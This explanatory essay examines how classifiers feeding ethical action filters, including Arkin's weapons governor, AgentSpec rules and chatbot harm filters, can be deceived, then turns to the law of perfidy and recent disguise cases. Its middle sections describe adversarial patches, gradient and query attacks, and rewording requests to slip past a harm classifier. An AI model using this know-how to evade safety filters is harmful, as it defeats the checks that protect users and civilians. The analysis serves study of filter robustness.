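# Deceiving the classifiers that ethical filters depend on

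## What an action filter checks and where its facts come from

An action filter checks each action a machine proposes against a set of rules, then approves or blocks it. It sits between the part of the system that chooses what to do and the part that does it. Engineers have designed such filters for armed robots that must not fire on the wounded, software agents that move money or delete files, and chatbots that must not help anyone build malware. Filters are appealing because a person can read and correct a short list of rules, which is rarely possible with the system that proposes the actions.

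The rules refer to predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the situation, such as "the target is a combatant" or "the request is harmful". To apply a rule, something has to establish whether the predicate is true, and then logic turns the answer into a verdict. The logic is simple and dependable, so if the predicate is misjudged, even a correct rule yields a wrong verdict.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules that software enforces on AI agents, meaning language models that can use tools. Each rule has a trigger, one or more predicates and an enforcement. In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the user's son. Before any transfer, the rule checks the predicate "is to family member" and, if it is false, makes the agent stop and ask the user. Suppose, going beyond the paper's example, that a fraudster has managed to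 get his own account number saved under Bob's name in the contact list that the predicate consults. The predicate then returns true, so the agent sends the money to the fraudster without stopping to ask the user, even though nobody has changed the rule.

How hard a predicate is to forge depends on where its fact comes from. A test for destructive commands can look for a deletion command in the text the agent is about to run. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes filters made of short Python checks on the arguments of a tool call and on the state of a database. To deceive one of these filters, an opponent has to get false data into the call or the database. But AgentSpec also has predicates for whether an object is fragile and whether a message contains sensitive information, and often no record holds the answer. A classifier, a model that sorts images or texts into categories, usually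 has to examine the object or message instead, and it can misjudge an input even when everything else in the system works as designed.

Perception errors can make an action filter wrong in two ways, which control theory can express compactly. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses the word "shield" for an action filter. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of acting on incomplete observations.) Its "perfect-perception shield" is a function Ω that assigns to each true state of the world s the set Ω(s) of actions that the rules permit there. A real machine has only an estimate ŝ of that state from its perception, and a filter that treats the estimate as the true state permits the actions in Ω(ŝ). A wrongful approval is an action in Ω(ŝ) but not in Ω(s), which the filter permits against its rules because perception reported a predicate wrongly.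 A wrongful block is an action in Ω(s) but not in Ω(ŝ).

### The ethical governor, step by step

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and colleagues designed one of the most detailed action filters for weapons and built a prototype in a simulator by 2009. They called it the ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes it as a bolt-on part between the robot's controller and its actuators. If the controller proposes a lethal response that the rules forbid, the governor blocks it or substitutes an acceptable alternative.

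The process begins with the perceptual system, which returns a pair (p, λ) for each candidate target, where p is a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and λ is a measure of certainty. The operators set a certainty threshold τ for each class before the mission. According to *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of lecture slides on Arkin's formalism (Briggs, 2010), the robot does nothing (the response ∅) whenever λ is below τ. Arkin and colleagues add that a robot in this position could use tactics that raise its certainty, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first.

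Next, an evidence generator turns the data into logical assertions. It takes in perception data, the proposed response, mission information such as the boundaries of the permitted area, and any outside intelligence. It then writes assertions such as "the target is within the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility" to a blackboard, a shared store that the reasoning component reads. The governor rebuilds this evidence every time the controller proposes a response. From this point on, the rule-checking no longer uses the certainty score. With a threshold of 0.90, targets scored at 0.91 and 0.999 produce the same assertion, "target discriminated".

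The governor then tests the prohibitions, which its designers derived from the laws of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that define when a force may fire). If any active prohibition is true, the interpreter sends a suppression message to the "lethality permitter", the gate in front of the actuators, and the weapon does not fire.

The robot can fire only if it passes that test and at least one obligation is also true, such as an order to engage enemy convoys in the area. Arkin describes this obligation as coming from a human commander in a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. If no obligation is true, the robot continues its mission without firing.

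The filter checks proportionality last. A collateral damage estimator searches the available weapons, targeting patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to neutralise the target with the least harm to everyone else. If no combination is acceptable given the target's military value, the robot does not engage. This step also depends on perception, because the system can only estimate harm to bystanders it has detected.

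Written as one condition, with D for "target discriminated", F₁ to Fₘ for the prohibitions, O₁ to Oₙ for the obligations and P for "a proportionate attack exists", the governor approves an attack only if

D ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". All of this runs inside a loop that requires prior authorisation for lethal force, military necessity, and someone who has assumed responsibility.

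### A correct rule and a missing fact

One prohibition in the prototype protects cultural property. Its logical form is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". In a simulated mission, a drone detected enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, inside the zone where it had permission to attack. The evidence generator set both conditions to true, so the prohibition applied and the governor suppressed the attack.

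In a hypothetical variant of the same mission, the robot's perception misses the cemetery, perhaps because the map is old or someone has covered the gravestones. The soldiers are still enemy soldiers, so the first half of the conjunction is true. But the cemetery is never recorded on the blackboard, so the second half is false. The prohibition therefore isn't triggered, and the governor finds no violation of the law of war. If an order to engage such groups is in force and the estimated damage is acceptable, the robot attacks people at a funeral even though a correctly written rule against doing so is active in its memory.

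The governor requires positive evidence about the target, since λ has to reach τ before anything else can happen, but it accepts the absence of evidence about the surroundings. The blackboard shows no landmark both when there is none and when the camera failed to pick one out. Likewise, the algorithm calls friendly forces to take surrendered or wounded people prisoner only once something has reported the surrender or the wound.

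### What the design assumes about perception

Arkin and colleagues propose the governor as a way to decide what a machine should do once it has good information. They explicitly assume that accurate target discrimination, with measures of uncertainty attached, can be achieved despite the fog of war, but they concede that this was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations".

*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a paper by Arkin, explains their grounds for optimism more fully. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. It can carry sensors that people lack, combine many sources quickly, and act without fear or anger. It also need not fall into "scenario fulfilment", the habit of bending new information to fit an expected story, which Arkin counts among the likely causes of the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.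 Some of this would also help against deception, since a robot that can hold fire can take a second look, and several sensors are harder to fool than one. But these are reasons to expect fewer mistakes on average, and an opponent will look for the mistakes that remain. The same paper lists algorithms that can tell combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining". In 2017 Arkin still put battlefield use of ethical autonomy "a decade or two away".

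The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the gap a central objection. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he points out that a governor does nothing to solve the problem of identifying and classifying objects in complex surroundings. The machine would have to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and a badly wounded soldier, whom the law protects, from one lying in ambush. Even recognising a rifle would not establish that the person carrying it is a combatant, because in many places civilians carry weapons as a matter of male honour. Combatant status therefore depends on context and often on politics. Sparrow also thinks that ethics cannot be reduced to ranked rules, but his objection about perception would stand even if it could. He grants that the difficulty is smaller in restricted settings, since there are few civilians in anti-submarine warfare, and tanks and military aircraft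 have distinctive shapes and radar signatures.

Scarbro and Mangal measured how perception errors can affect a filter with sound rules. In one of their simulations, an aircraft must follow the centre line of a taxiway, and a neural network estimates its position from camera images. Their underlying shield permits only actions that keep the aircraft within bounds, so no run would go out of bounds if perception were perfect. The researchers then gave the network realistic error rates. Their most careful method tracks every position consistent with the network's outputs so far, and permits an action only if it is likely enough to be safe from the worst of those positions. Even so, 25.5% of runs went out of bounds within 20 steps, and another 21.5% got stuck because the shield blocked every available action. With a simpler shield that used only the latest image, just 8.5% of runs went out of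 bounds, but only because the other 91.5% got stuck.

Those runs had no opponent. When the researchers searched for the most damaging error rates that their data could not rule out, the careful method's failures rose only a little, to 27%, while the stuck runs rose to 34.5%. This is still a mild adversary, limited to errors the network might plausibly have made anyway. In an earlier design, presented in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the network returns a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses, and an action must be safe in all of them. The guarantee holds if new images come from the same source as the calibration images, and someone who deliberately alters the scene breaks that condition.

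### Why a block is easier to cause than an approval

The governor's condition for approval is a chain of "ands", and one broken link is enough to stop an attack. Suppose that an attack is lawful and the governor would rightly approve it. To cause a wrongful block, an opponent needs one false report. Any of these will do:

- certainty about the target falls below τ;
- a single prohibition comes out true, for instance because a tank appears to stand next to a hospital.

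A wrongful approval requires the filter to find all at once that it has identified the target as lawful, that no prohibition applies, that an obligation is met and that the estimated damage is acceptable. Arkin's design favours holding fire, which makes sense if killing a protected person is worse than letting an enemy go. Some designers go further and confine the software to aborting attacks that a human has ordered. But favouring restraint helps fighters who can make themselves look protected. The law of war forbids the worst form of this, perfidy, in which a fighter feigns protected status in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy who respects it.

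The asymmetry is weaker than the formula suggests, for two reasons. First, many of the conditions the formula counts may already hold. At the cemetery, the soldiers and the order to engage were real, so one missing fact was enough. Second, several predicates may draw on the same classifier. Suppose, for illustration, that an opponent must falsify three predicates and has an even chance with each. If the three come from independent sources, the chance of success is one in eight. If a single classifier feeds all three, the chance is one in two, the same as for a single check.

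The asymmetry is also specific to this design. Many filters for software agents allow an action unless a rule fires, so they wrongly approve any bad action that triggers no rule. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used AgentSpec this way as a baseline in a test of methods for detecting misbehaving agents. The monitor had three rules, against destructive file deletion, sending data out by web request and access to system files. A recorded run counted as unsafe if any rule fired and as benign otherwise. The rules were not aimed at the failures under study, such as an agent drifting from its role or rewriting its goal.

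### A villager and a threshold of 0.90

The following numbers are invented. A villager walks along a road inside a mission area. The governor's threshold for "combatant" is 0.90, and the classifier gives the villager a score of 0.05. An opponent who wants the robot's owners to kill a civilian, perhaps to discredit them, then alters what the camera sees, which raises the score to 0.93. One known method is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes an image classifier err.

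| Check | Before the change | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combatant score λ | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Target discriminated (λ at least 0.90)? | No | Yes |
| Prohibition: target is a civilian | Not reached | False, since the same classifier reports a combatant |
| Prohibition: hospital or landmark nearby | Not reached | False, and correctly so |
| Obligation: engage combatants in this area | Not reached | True |
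| Proportionality | Not reached | Acceptable, since no bystander is in range |
| Verdict | Block | Approve |

The change to one number made four entries in the right-hand column wrong: discrimination, the civilian prohibition, the obligation and proportionality. The proportionality error is easy to overlook. It occurs because the damage estimator counts harm to noncombatants, and the villager is no longer classified as one. The check on hospitals and landmarks worked correctly but did not affect the outcome.

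A second asymmetry is how far an opponent has to move the score. Many classifiers compute a score on an unbounded scale and then convert it to a number between 0 and 1. The natural way to undo the conversion is to take the log-odds, ln(λ/(1−λ)). On that scale the villager starts at −2.94 and the threshold is 2.20, so the opponent has to raise the villager's score by 5.14. A real combatant with a score of 0.95, or 2.94 in log-odds, falls below the threshold if the opponent lowers the score by just 0.75, about a seventh as much. Raising the threshold increases the villager's distance from it but reduces the combatant's, and at 0.96 the governor would block the attack on this combatant without any action by an opponent.

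### The same structure in a text filter

A harm classifier is a model that judges whether a request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answer, falls in a prohibited category. It fits the same scheme, with text in place of the camera image and "the request is harmful" as the predicate. The classifier returns a score, which the filter compares with a threshold, and the rule is simply not to answer a harmful request. The governor blocks fire until the combatant score is high enough, whereas a typical harm filter lets the chatbot answer unless the harm score is high enough. An opponent who wants a forbidden answer therefore has to lower the score by wording the request so that it reads as harmless while still asking for the same thing. The rule has no second condition like the commander's order, and often no other predicate to falsify. After a wrongful approval, the chatbot helps with something its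 rules forbid, such as malware. An example of a wrongful block is refusing to answer a nurse who asks about a lethal dose in order to avoid one.

### What the opponent can reach

How feasible any of this is depends on the opponent's access to the classifier. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, a short summary of that work, uses the usual names for the two ends of the range, white-box for an attacker with full knowledge of the system and black-box for one with only limited access to it. Vassilev's presentation of the NIST taxonomy also includes a gray-box category and lists query access as a separate capability, alongside control over the model, its source code or its training data.

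An opponent with full access has a copy of the model, including the numbers it learned in training. The opponent can use these numbers to calculate whether making each pixel of an image lighter or darker would raise the combatant score, and by how much. They can then make many small changes that raise the score and check the result in private before showing the image to the real system.

An opponent who can only query the model has to work by trial and error, changing the input and checking the output each time. This is easier if the model returns scores rather than only verdicts. Suppose a first attempt raises the villager's score from 0.05 to 0.07. An opponent who sees the scores learns that the change helped and can build on it, while one who sees only "block" both times learns almost nothing. The queries can also show up in the owner's logs, where a long run of near-identical inputs may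 stand out.

Opponents' access to the classifier varies greatly between settings. Anyone with an account can query a public chatbot as often as the company allows. Querying an armed drone means putting something in front of it and watching whether it fires, which few people could do more than a handful of times. But a drone can crash or fall into enemy hands, and if the classifier runs on board and its owners have not protected it well, whoever recovers the wreck may gain full access. Opponents who have no copy of the classifier and cannot query it can still build an attack against their own model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

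## Disguise in war: lawful ruses and forbidden perfidy

Soldiers were deceiving their enemies long before anyone built a classifier, and the law of war permits most of this deception. Lawful deceptions are called ruses, and include camouflage and decoys. The law forbids perfidy because it abuses protected status, the legal position of people whom nobody may attack, such as civilians, medics, the wounded and people who are surrendering.

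The distinction between ruses and perfidy dates back at least to the eighteenth century, when the Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek allowed every deceit in war except perfidy (Watts, 2014, *Law-of-War Perfidy*). The Lieber Code, which the United States issued to its armies in 1863, similarly accepted deception as "a just and necessary means of hostility" but allowed the death penalty for treacherous attempts to injure an enemy, on the grounds that they were so dangerous and so hard to guard against (Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis, 2015, *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*).

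### Article 37, element by element

Article 37 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, gives the fullest modern definition of perfidy. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary "by resort to perfidy", which means inviting an adversary's confidence that the law of armed conflict protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, "with intent to betray that confidence".

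There has to be an act that invites belief. A sniper who keeps quiet in an attic has invited nobody to believe anything. The belief can run in either direction. A fighter who raises a white flag leads the enemy to think that he must hold his fire, while one who poses as a medic and beckons to a wounded enemy leads that enemy to think that he himself is safe. (Whether a machine can hold such a belief, and so be a victim of perfidy, is a separate problem.)

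The belief must also concern protection under the law of armed conflict. According to Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a moral expectation or protection under another body of law is not enough. For example, a fighter who gives a patrol his word of honour that a road is clear and then ambushes the patrol has betrayed its trust, but that trust did not come from the law of armed conflict.

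Perfidy also requires an intent to betray. A soldier who surrenders sincerely, then panics and grabs a rifle, did not mean to betray anyone when he put his hands up. He loses his protection because he has committed a hostile act, but he has not committed perfidy. Henderson and colleagues note that the treaty is unclear about whether to judge the betrayal objectively or by what the attacker had in mind.

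Finally, Article 37 forbids perfidy only when it leads to a death, an injury or a capture. A man who waves a false white flag, fires and misses has therefore not broken this particular rule. According to *Treachery and Perfidy*, a US Army training text, the International Committee of the Red Cross could not win support for an absolute ban at the diplomatic conference. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) argues that the law should punish attempts as well.

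The article gives four examples:

- feigning a wish to negotiate under a flag of truce, or feigning surrender;
- feigning wounds or sickness;
- feigning civilian status;
- feigning protected status with the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or of a state outside the conflict.

The third has an exception. Combatants must normally distinguish themselves from civilians while attacking or preparing to attack, but Article 44 recognises that some fighters cannot do so because of the nature of the hostilities. They remain combatants if they carry their arms openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for an attack. Fighters who do this do not commit perfidy merely by having no uniform.

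### Which harms count

The older rule, in the Hague Regulations (*Laws and Customs of War on Land*, 1907), is narrower. It forbids killing or wounding enemies "treacherously", but does not define the word or mention capture. Henderson and colleagues explain that the two treaties operate side by side, and that the Hague wording remains the treaty rule for states that never joined the Protocol. Lawyers disagree about whether treachery and perfidy are the same.

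The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, made breaking the ban a war crime but kept the narrower list of harms, which omits capture. Under the court's *Elements of Crimes*, prosecutors must show that the accused invited the belief in protection, intended to betray it, and used it to kill or injure someone on the other side. A similar crime applies in conflicts that are not between states, but the deceived person must be a "combatant adversary".

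Damage to property alone is not perfidy under any of these texts. Saboteurs who pose as civilians to burn an empty fuel depot, and hurt no one, have not committed perfidy, though they may have broken other rules.

States disagree about whether the law forbids using perfidy to capture an enemy. *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article, lists 175 ratifications by June 2025. The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. The Protocol's ban on perfidious capture can bind them only if it has also become customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The ICRC holds that it has. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, the US military says in its manual that inviting an enemy's trust in order to capture him may be lawful.

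In 2008, Colombian forces used a white helicopter and a cover story about a humanitarian organisation to rescue hostages from the FARC, a guerrilla army, and captured two of the guerrillas. If perfidious capture is unlawful in such a conflict, the operation looks like a breach, yet almost all governments and human rights organisations accepted it. Their acceptance is some evidence for the narrower view, that the prohibition does not cover capture in such conflicts, although they may simply have been reluctant to condemn a rescue.

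Judges have done little to settle such questions. Case Matrix Network, which runs a database on international crimes, found no international case law on the Rome Statute crime, though it records a Nigerian case about rebels who feigned civilian status. Jackson's *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts* gives a bomb in an ambulance in Diyala, Iraq, in January 2011 as an example of perfidy, but reports little or no evidence of prosecutions in non-international conflicts.

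Watts thinks states gave up too much to get precise definitions. In Watts's account, twentieth-century treaties turned "perfidy" from an intuitively understood word for betrayal of trust into a technical term that covers much less. A narrow crime may be easier to prosecute, but there have been hardly any prosecutions so far.

### Flags, uniforms and emblems

Misusing certain signs is a separate breach, which closes some of the gaps. Articles 38 and 39 of the Protocol forbid improper use of the red cross and red crescent, the flag of truce and the emblem of cultural property, and any unauthorised use of the United Nations emblem. They also forbid using neutral states' flags and uniforms in a conflict. Fighters may not wear the enemy's uniform while attacking, or to shield or assist military operations. These rules apply even if nobody dies. If the saboteurs at the fuel depot had arrived in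 a van with a red cross on it, they would have broken the law as soon as they used the emblem.

The criminal version again requires more proof. For each of these offences, the International Criminal Court requires proof that the misuse caused death or serious injury and that the accused knew it could. For the truce flag, prosecutors must also show that the accused pretended to want to negotiate.

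Warships have a special licence to fly a false flag as they approach, provided that they lower it and raise their own before opening fire. They may not pose as hospital ships or as passenger liners with civilians on board, or send false distress calls. These distinctions contributed to decades of argument about the Australian cruiser HMAS Sydney, lost in 1941 after it came inexplicably close to the disguised German raider Kormoran. Some people concluded that the Germans must have feigned surrender or an emergency. In 2009 an Australian inquiry spent thirty-four pages on such theories and, Henderson and colleagues report, found no evidence for any of them. The case shows that a successful deception is not in itself a sign of perfidy.

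Customary international law requires a military aircraft to carry an external mark of its nationality and military character if it is to fight in a war between states. Henderson and colleagues found no equivalent rule for other conflicts, and no general duty to mark land vehicles in any conflict.

### Ruses and perfidy side by side

Article 37 lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses. They mislead the enemy about where forces are, how strong they are or what they plan, but not about whom the law protects. The Ukrainian Red Cross, in *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?*, gives the standard example of perfidy, the forbidden kind of deception: a combatant pretends to be wounded and then kills whoever comes to help. Each pair below compares a lawful ruse with an act of perfidy that uses as similar a physical trick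 as possible.

| Lawful ruse | Perfidy, if it leads to death or injury |
| --- | --- |
| A soldier lies still under leaves and shoots at a patrol as it passes | A soldier lies still as if badly wounded and shoots the medic who kneels down |
| A crew hides a gun under netting and fires from it | A crew hides a gun in a tent marked with a red cross and fires from it |
| A radio operator sends a false message about where the attack will come | A radio operator sends a false offer to surrender, and his unit shoots the soldiers who come to accept it |
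| A warship flies a false flag, lowers it, raises its own and fires | A warship sends a false distress call and fires on the ship that comes to help |

A soldier who feigns a wound to draw a medic close and attack exploits the medic's legal duty to care for the wounded. A camouflaged soldier may be just as deadly, and the patrol he deceives may feel just as cheated, but he does not exploit a legal duty to do it.

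A ruse usually misleads an action filter about a fact such as whether a tank is present, while perfidy makes it wrongly classify a person as protected. Tyres laid on a parked bomber to confuse an image-matching missile are therefore a ruse, however new the technology they are meant to fool.

### Civilian clothes near Pokrovsk

In the autumn of 2025, Ukrainian soldiers reported that Russian troops were entering Pokrovsk, a besieged city in eastern Ukraine, in civilian clothes. A drone pilot told Deutsche Welle that Russians came in alone or in pairs, posed as civilians and stayed undetected for months (Nynko and Sokolova-Stekh, 2025). A reconnaissance officer said it was very difficult to tell enemies from civilians.

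On 19 November the commander of Ukraine's 68th Jaeger Brigade, who uses the codename Liutyi, said that the Russians had instructions to change their clothes. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian soldiers fighting disguised as civilians in Pokrovsk, Ukraine's military says* (2025) quotes him as saying that his troops sometimes identified the enemy only after a firefight had begun, "because civilians will not open fire on our units".

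Ukraine's 7th Corps told the news site Militarnyi that Russian troops were disguising themselves to avoid attack by drones and artillery. According to Militarnyi's *Russian Troops Use "Goat" Tactic*, the corps also said that women soldiers posed as local residents and carried ammunition and radio batteries in ordinary bags. If this is right, the disguise was meant partly to fool operators who had to decide from a small moving image on a screen whether someone was a lawful target. The intended result was a wrongful block, in which the operator mistakes a soldier for a civilian and holds fire.

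These accounts come from one side in the war, and most of the speakers are anonymous. A reporter from the German newspaper Bild also published a video of men in black sportswear and trainers without insignia. The video supports the claim about clothing, but clothes alone cannot establish what the men did next or what orders they had. Militarnyi adds that analysts connect the clothing with low morale and a shortage of proper equipment. If they are right, some of it reflects a supply problem more than an attempt to deceive. Still, a pilot, a reconnaissance officer, a brigade commander and a corps press office gave broadly the same description, and the tactic would plainly help troops trying to get past drones.

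Even if every report is accurate, not every man in a tracksuit committed perfidy. The Kyiv Independent states that any Russian soldier who changes into civilian clothing commits a war crime, which is broader than the treaty texts. A soldier who walks past a drone in disguise and hides in a cellar has not yet committed perfidy, because he has not killed, injured or captured anyone. He may have broken the duty to distinguish himself from civilians, and if the enemy catches him preparing an attack with his weapon concealed, he can lose prisoner-of-war status, though he must still receive equivalent treatment. If he shoots soldiers who let him approach because they took him for a resident, that is perfidy. It is harder to classify a soldier whose disguise gets him past the drone on Monday and who ambushes a patrol that never saw him on Thursday. The Rome Statute crime requires that he made use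 of the false belief in the killing, so a court would have to decide whether Monday's deception was connected closely enough to Thursday's ambush.

Real residents have the most to lose. Article 50 of the Protocol requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt, but every infiltrator who opens fire gives soldiers a reason to presume the opposite. The US armed forces objected to this presumption. Air University's *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* quotes the American manual's view that customary law contained no such presumption and that irregular fighters might exploit one. The Department of Defense has since updated that guidance, and its *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced a much fuller treatment of how to decide whether someone is a lawful target.

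### The aircraft of 2 September 2025

The reported disguise at Pokrovsk was mainly a way to avoid being shot, but in the other recent case the disguised party was the attacker. On 2 September 2025 a US military aircraft attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs. The attack killed eleven people, two of them in a second strike after they had survived the first. In January 2026 American newspapers reported that the aircraft had looked civilian.

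Accounts of the plane's paint differ slightly. Officials told Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, in the New York Times report *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane*, that the military had painted it to look like a civilian plane. But three people familiar with the matter acknowledged only that it was not the usual military grey and had no military markings, and officials would not describe its exact appearance. Plane-spotters had photographed a white Boeing 737 with a blue stripe and no military markings at an airport in the US Virgin Islands that month, though nobody has confirmed that it was the same aircraft. The Washington Post's *U.S. plane used in boat strike was made to look like civilian aircraft* describes a fleet of crewed Air Force planes in civilian colours. One official told the newspaper that this plane had been painted before the operation and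 not for the strike. Both newspapers reported that the plane carried its weapons inside, out of sight of the people on the boat.

The difference between "civilian paint" and "no military markings" matters legally. Leaving an aircraft unmarked fails to identify it, whereas perfidy requires an act that invites a false belief. The customary duty to mark military aircraft does not settle the matter, because it applies to wars between states and the administration claims to be fighting criminal gangs. Scholars also disagree about whether killing with military equipment disguised as a civilian object is perfidy. After a bomb in an ordinary-looking vehicle killed the Hezbollah leader Imad Mughniyah in Damascus in 2008, Rogier Bartels argued that it is, and Kevin Jon Heller argued that it is not.

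Sources told both newspapers that the plane was broadcasting as a military aircraft, and the Times specified that its transponder sent a military tail number. This suggests that the crew was not hiding its identity from everyone. Several experts told Savage and colleagues that the signal would not make the attack lawful, since the people on the boat probably had no equipment to receive it. The people killed in the attack would have seen what looked like a civilian plane.

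It is unclear whether the boat's crew believed the plane was civilian. Officials who had seen the video, or heard it described, said that the plane flew low enough to be visible and that the boat turned back towards Venezuela, apparently after its crew noticed the plane. The turn may suggest that the crew did not feel safe, but smugglers might well avoid a civilian plane that could report them, without expecting it to fire a missile. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force general and military lawyer, said that the attack was a war crime if the disguise kept people from realising that they should flee or surrender. Todd Huntley, a former Navy lawyer, told The Washington Post that arming such a plane for self-defence would be lawful, but that using it to attack while relying on its civilian appearance would not.

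The Pentagon answered that every aircraft goes through a process to ensure that it complies with the law of armed conflict before it enters service. That answer is about owning the plane and does not address Huntley's objection to how this one was used.

All of this assumes there was an armed conflict, which is widely disputed. The administration says President Trump determined that the country is in a conflict with 24 gangs and cartels. Huntley thinks there is no armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) calls the attacks extrajudicial executions, and adds that a disguised aircraft would break the law even under the administration's theory. If the critics are right that there was no armed conflict, perfidy is the wrong charge, because the ban on it is part of the law of war. The killings would then fall under human rights law and ordinary murder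 law, and the plane's appearance would hardly matter.

### Why false white flags are different

Watts describes the law of war as a trusted means of communication between enemies. A white flag, for example, lets someone tell the people trying to kill him that he has stopped fighting, and it works only if they believe it. The Army's *Treachery and Perfidy* likewise explains that perfidy is banned because soldiers who suspect the enemy of abusing a protection stop respecting it.

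A small calculation makes this exact. It is an illustration, with invented costs, and not a rule that any army uses. Let q be the share of white flags that are false. A squad sees a flag and can either honour it or shoot. If it honours a false flag, it walks into an ambush, at cost B. If it shoots at a true one, it wrongly kills a person who is surrendering, at cost K. Counting only these two costs, the expected cost of honouring the flag is qB and that of shooting is (1 − q)K. Honouring the flag is cheaper when

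qB < (1 − q)K, which is the same as q < K/(K + B).

If an ambush is four times as bad as a wrongful killing (B = 4K), the limit is 1/5, or 20%. With K = 1, the totals for a hundred flags are as follows.

| False flags in a hundred | Cost of honouring all | Cost of shooting at all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20 | 95 |
| 10 | 40 | 90 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 30 | 120 | 70 |

This reasoning can favour shooting even when most of the flags are sincere. Suppose fifty soldiers in a sector sincerely want to surrender. If twelve others raise false flags, 19% of the flags are false, and a squad that reasons this way still spares everyone. A thirteenth false flag raises the share to nearly 21%, and the same reasoning now favours shooting at all sixty-three. The cheats have destroyed a protection that mostly served other people, many of them on their own side.

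Unlike perfidy, decoys do not harm people who depend on the enemy's restraint. If half the tanks in a field are inflatable, the enemy wastes missiles or learns to look more closely. The law can therefore allow armies to deceive each other with dummies and netting.

### What the calculation leaves out

Above all, it leaves out the law. Article 41 of the Protocol forbids attacks on anyone who is, or in the circumstances should be, recognised as out of the fight. This includes a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender and commits no hostile act. The rule has no exception for sectors where 30% of surrenders are false. The Hague Regulations already forbade killing an enemy who had surrendered, and the Rome Statute makes it a war crime. A squad leader may act on evidence about the man in front of him, such as a hand closing on a grenade, but may not shoot him because other men faked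 surrender last week.

The older rules on truce envoys follow the same principle. Under *Laws and Customs of War on Land*, an envoy loses his immunity if there is clear and incontestable proof that he used his position to commit treachery, but later envoys keep theirs. The Protocol applies the principle to civilians as well. If one side unlawfully uses them as shields, the other must still take every precaution to protect them. The United States partly disagrees with the Protocol, objecting to its bans on reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to force an enemy back into compliance. It argues that these bans remove a deterrent that protects civilians. This objection concerns how a state may respond to violations and does not permit a squad to shoot people who are surrendering.

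The model also gives the squad only two choices, but real soldiers can stay behind cover and order the other side to drop their weapons and walk forward one at a time. This makes an ambush less dangerous. If it reduced B from four times K to the same as K, the limit would rise from 20% to 50%. An emblem that soldiers could authenticate would help by lowering q.

The value of q does not stay fixed either. Once soldiers start shooting at white flags, a false flag no longer brings the enemy into the open, so there is less reason to raise one. But soldiers who sincerely want to surrender also learn that a white flag will not save them. They fight on, and more people die on both sides. K and B do not include those deaths.

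The most awkward omission is that the two harms fall on different people. An ambush harms the squad, while a wrongful killing mainly harms a stranger in enemy uniform, whose life frightened people are likely to give little weight. If they count an ambush as ten times worse than a wrongful killing, the limit drops to 1/11, or about 9%. They will probably also be guessing at q from rumour, in which one ambush may count for more than many quiet surrenders. A flat duty to spare those who surrender means the decision doesn't depend on their estimate.

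## When the deceived party is a machine: perfidy and responsibility

Article 37 defines perfidy in terms of an adversary's confidence and belief. If software classifies a vehicle as an ambulance and a weapon therefore holds fire, perhaps nobody has believed anything. Lawyers disagree about whether deceiving a classifier can be perfidy, and about who is responsible when a deceived weapon kills civilians. Perfidy typically causes a filter to wrongly block an attack, whereas the dispute about responsibility mostly concerns attacks that a filter wrongly approves.

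### A convoy with false medical codes

*AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), an Articles of War piece by the legal scholars Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, begins with an imaginary ambush. A surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested road. The vehicles transmit recognised humanitarian transponder codes, move as an evacuation would, and match entries in a register of protected vehicles. The system classifies them as medical and recommends holding fire, and a second system that controls the weapons accepts the classification. Minutes later the vehicles, all unmanned, release loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target). The defenders are unprepared and suffer casualties.

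The system evaluated the predicate "the convoy is medical" as true, so a correct prohibition stopped a lawful attack. This would be a textbook case of perfidy if a soldier had seen a painted red cross and lowered his rifle, but no soldier looked at the convoy.

### The case for requiring a human mind

*Perfidy in Cyberspace* (Price, 2020), by a US Marine Corps lawyer, argues that perfidy requires a deceived person. It starts from an example in the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. An enemy sends malicious software to officials' pacemakers, which accept it as an update from the civilian manufacturer, and some of the officials die. Most of the manual's experts considered this perfidy, but a minority disagreed because they thought that confidence "presupposes human involvement". Price agrees with the minority.

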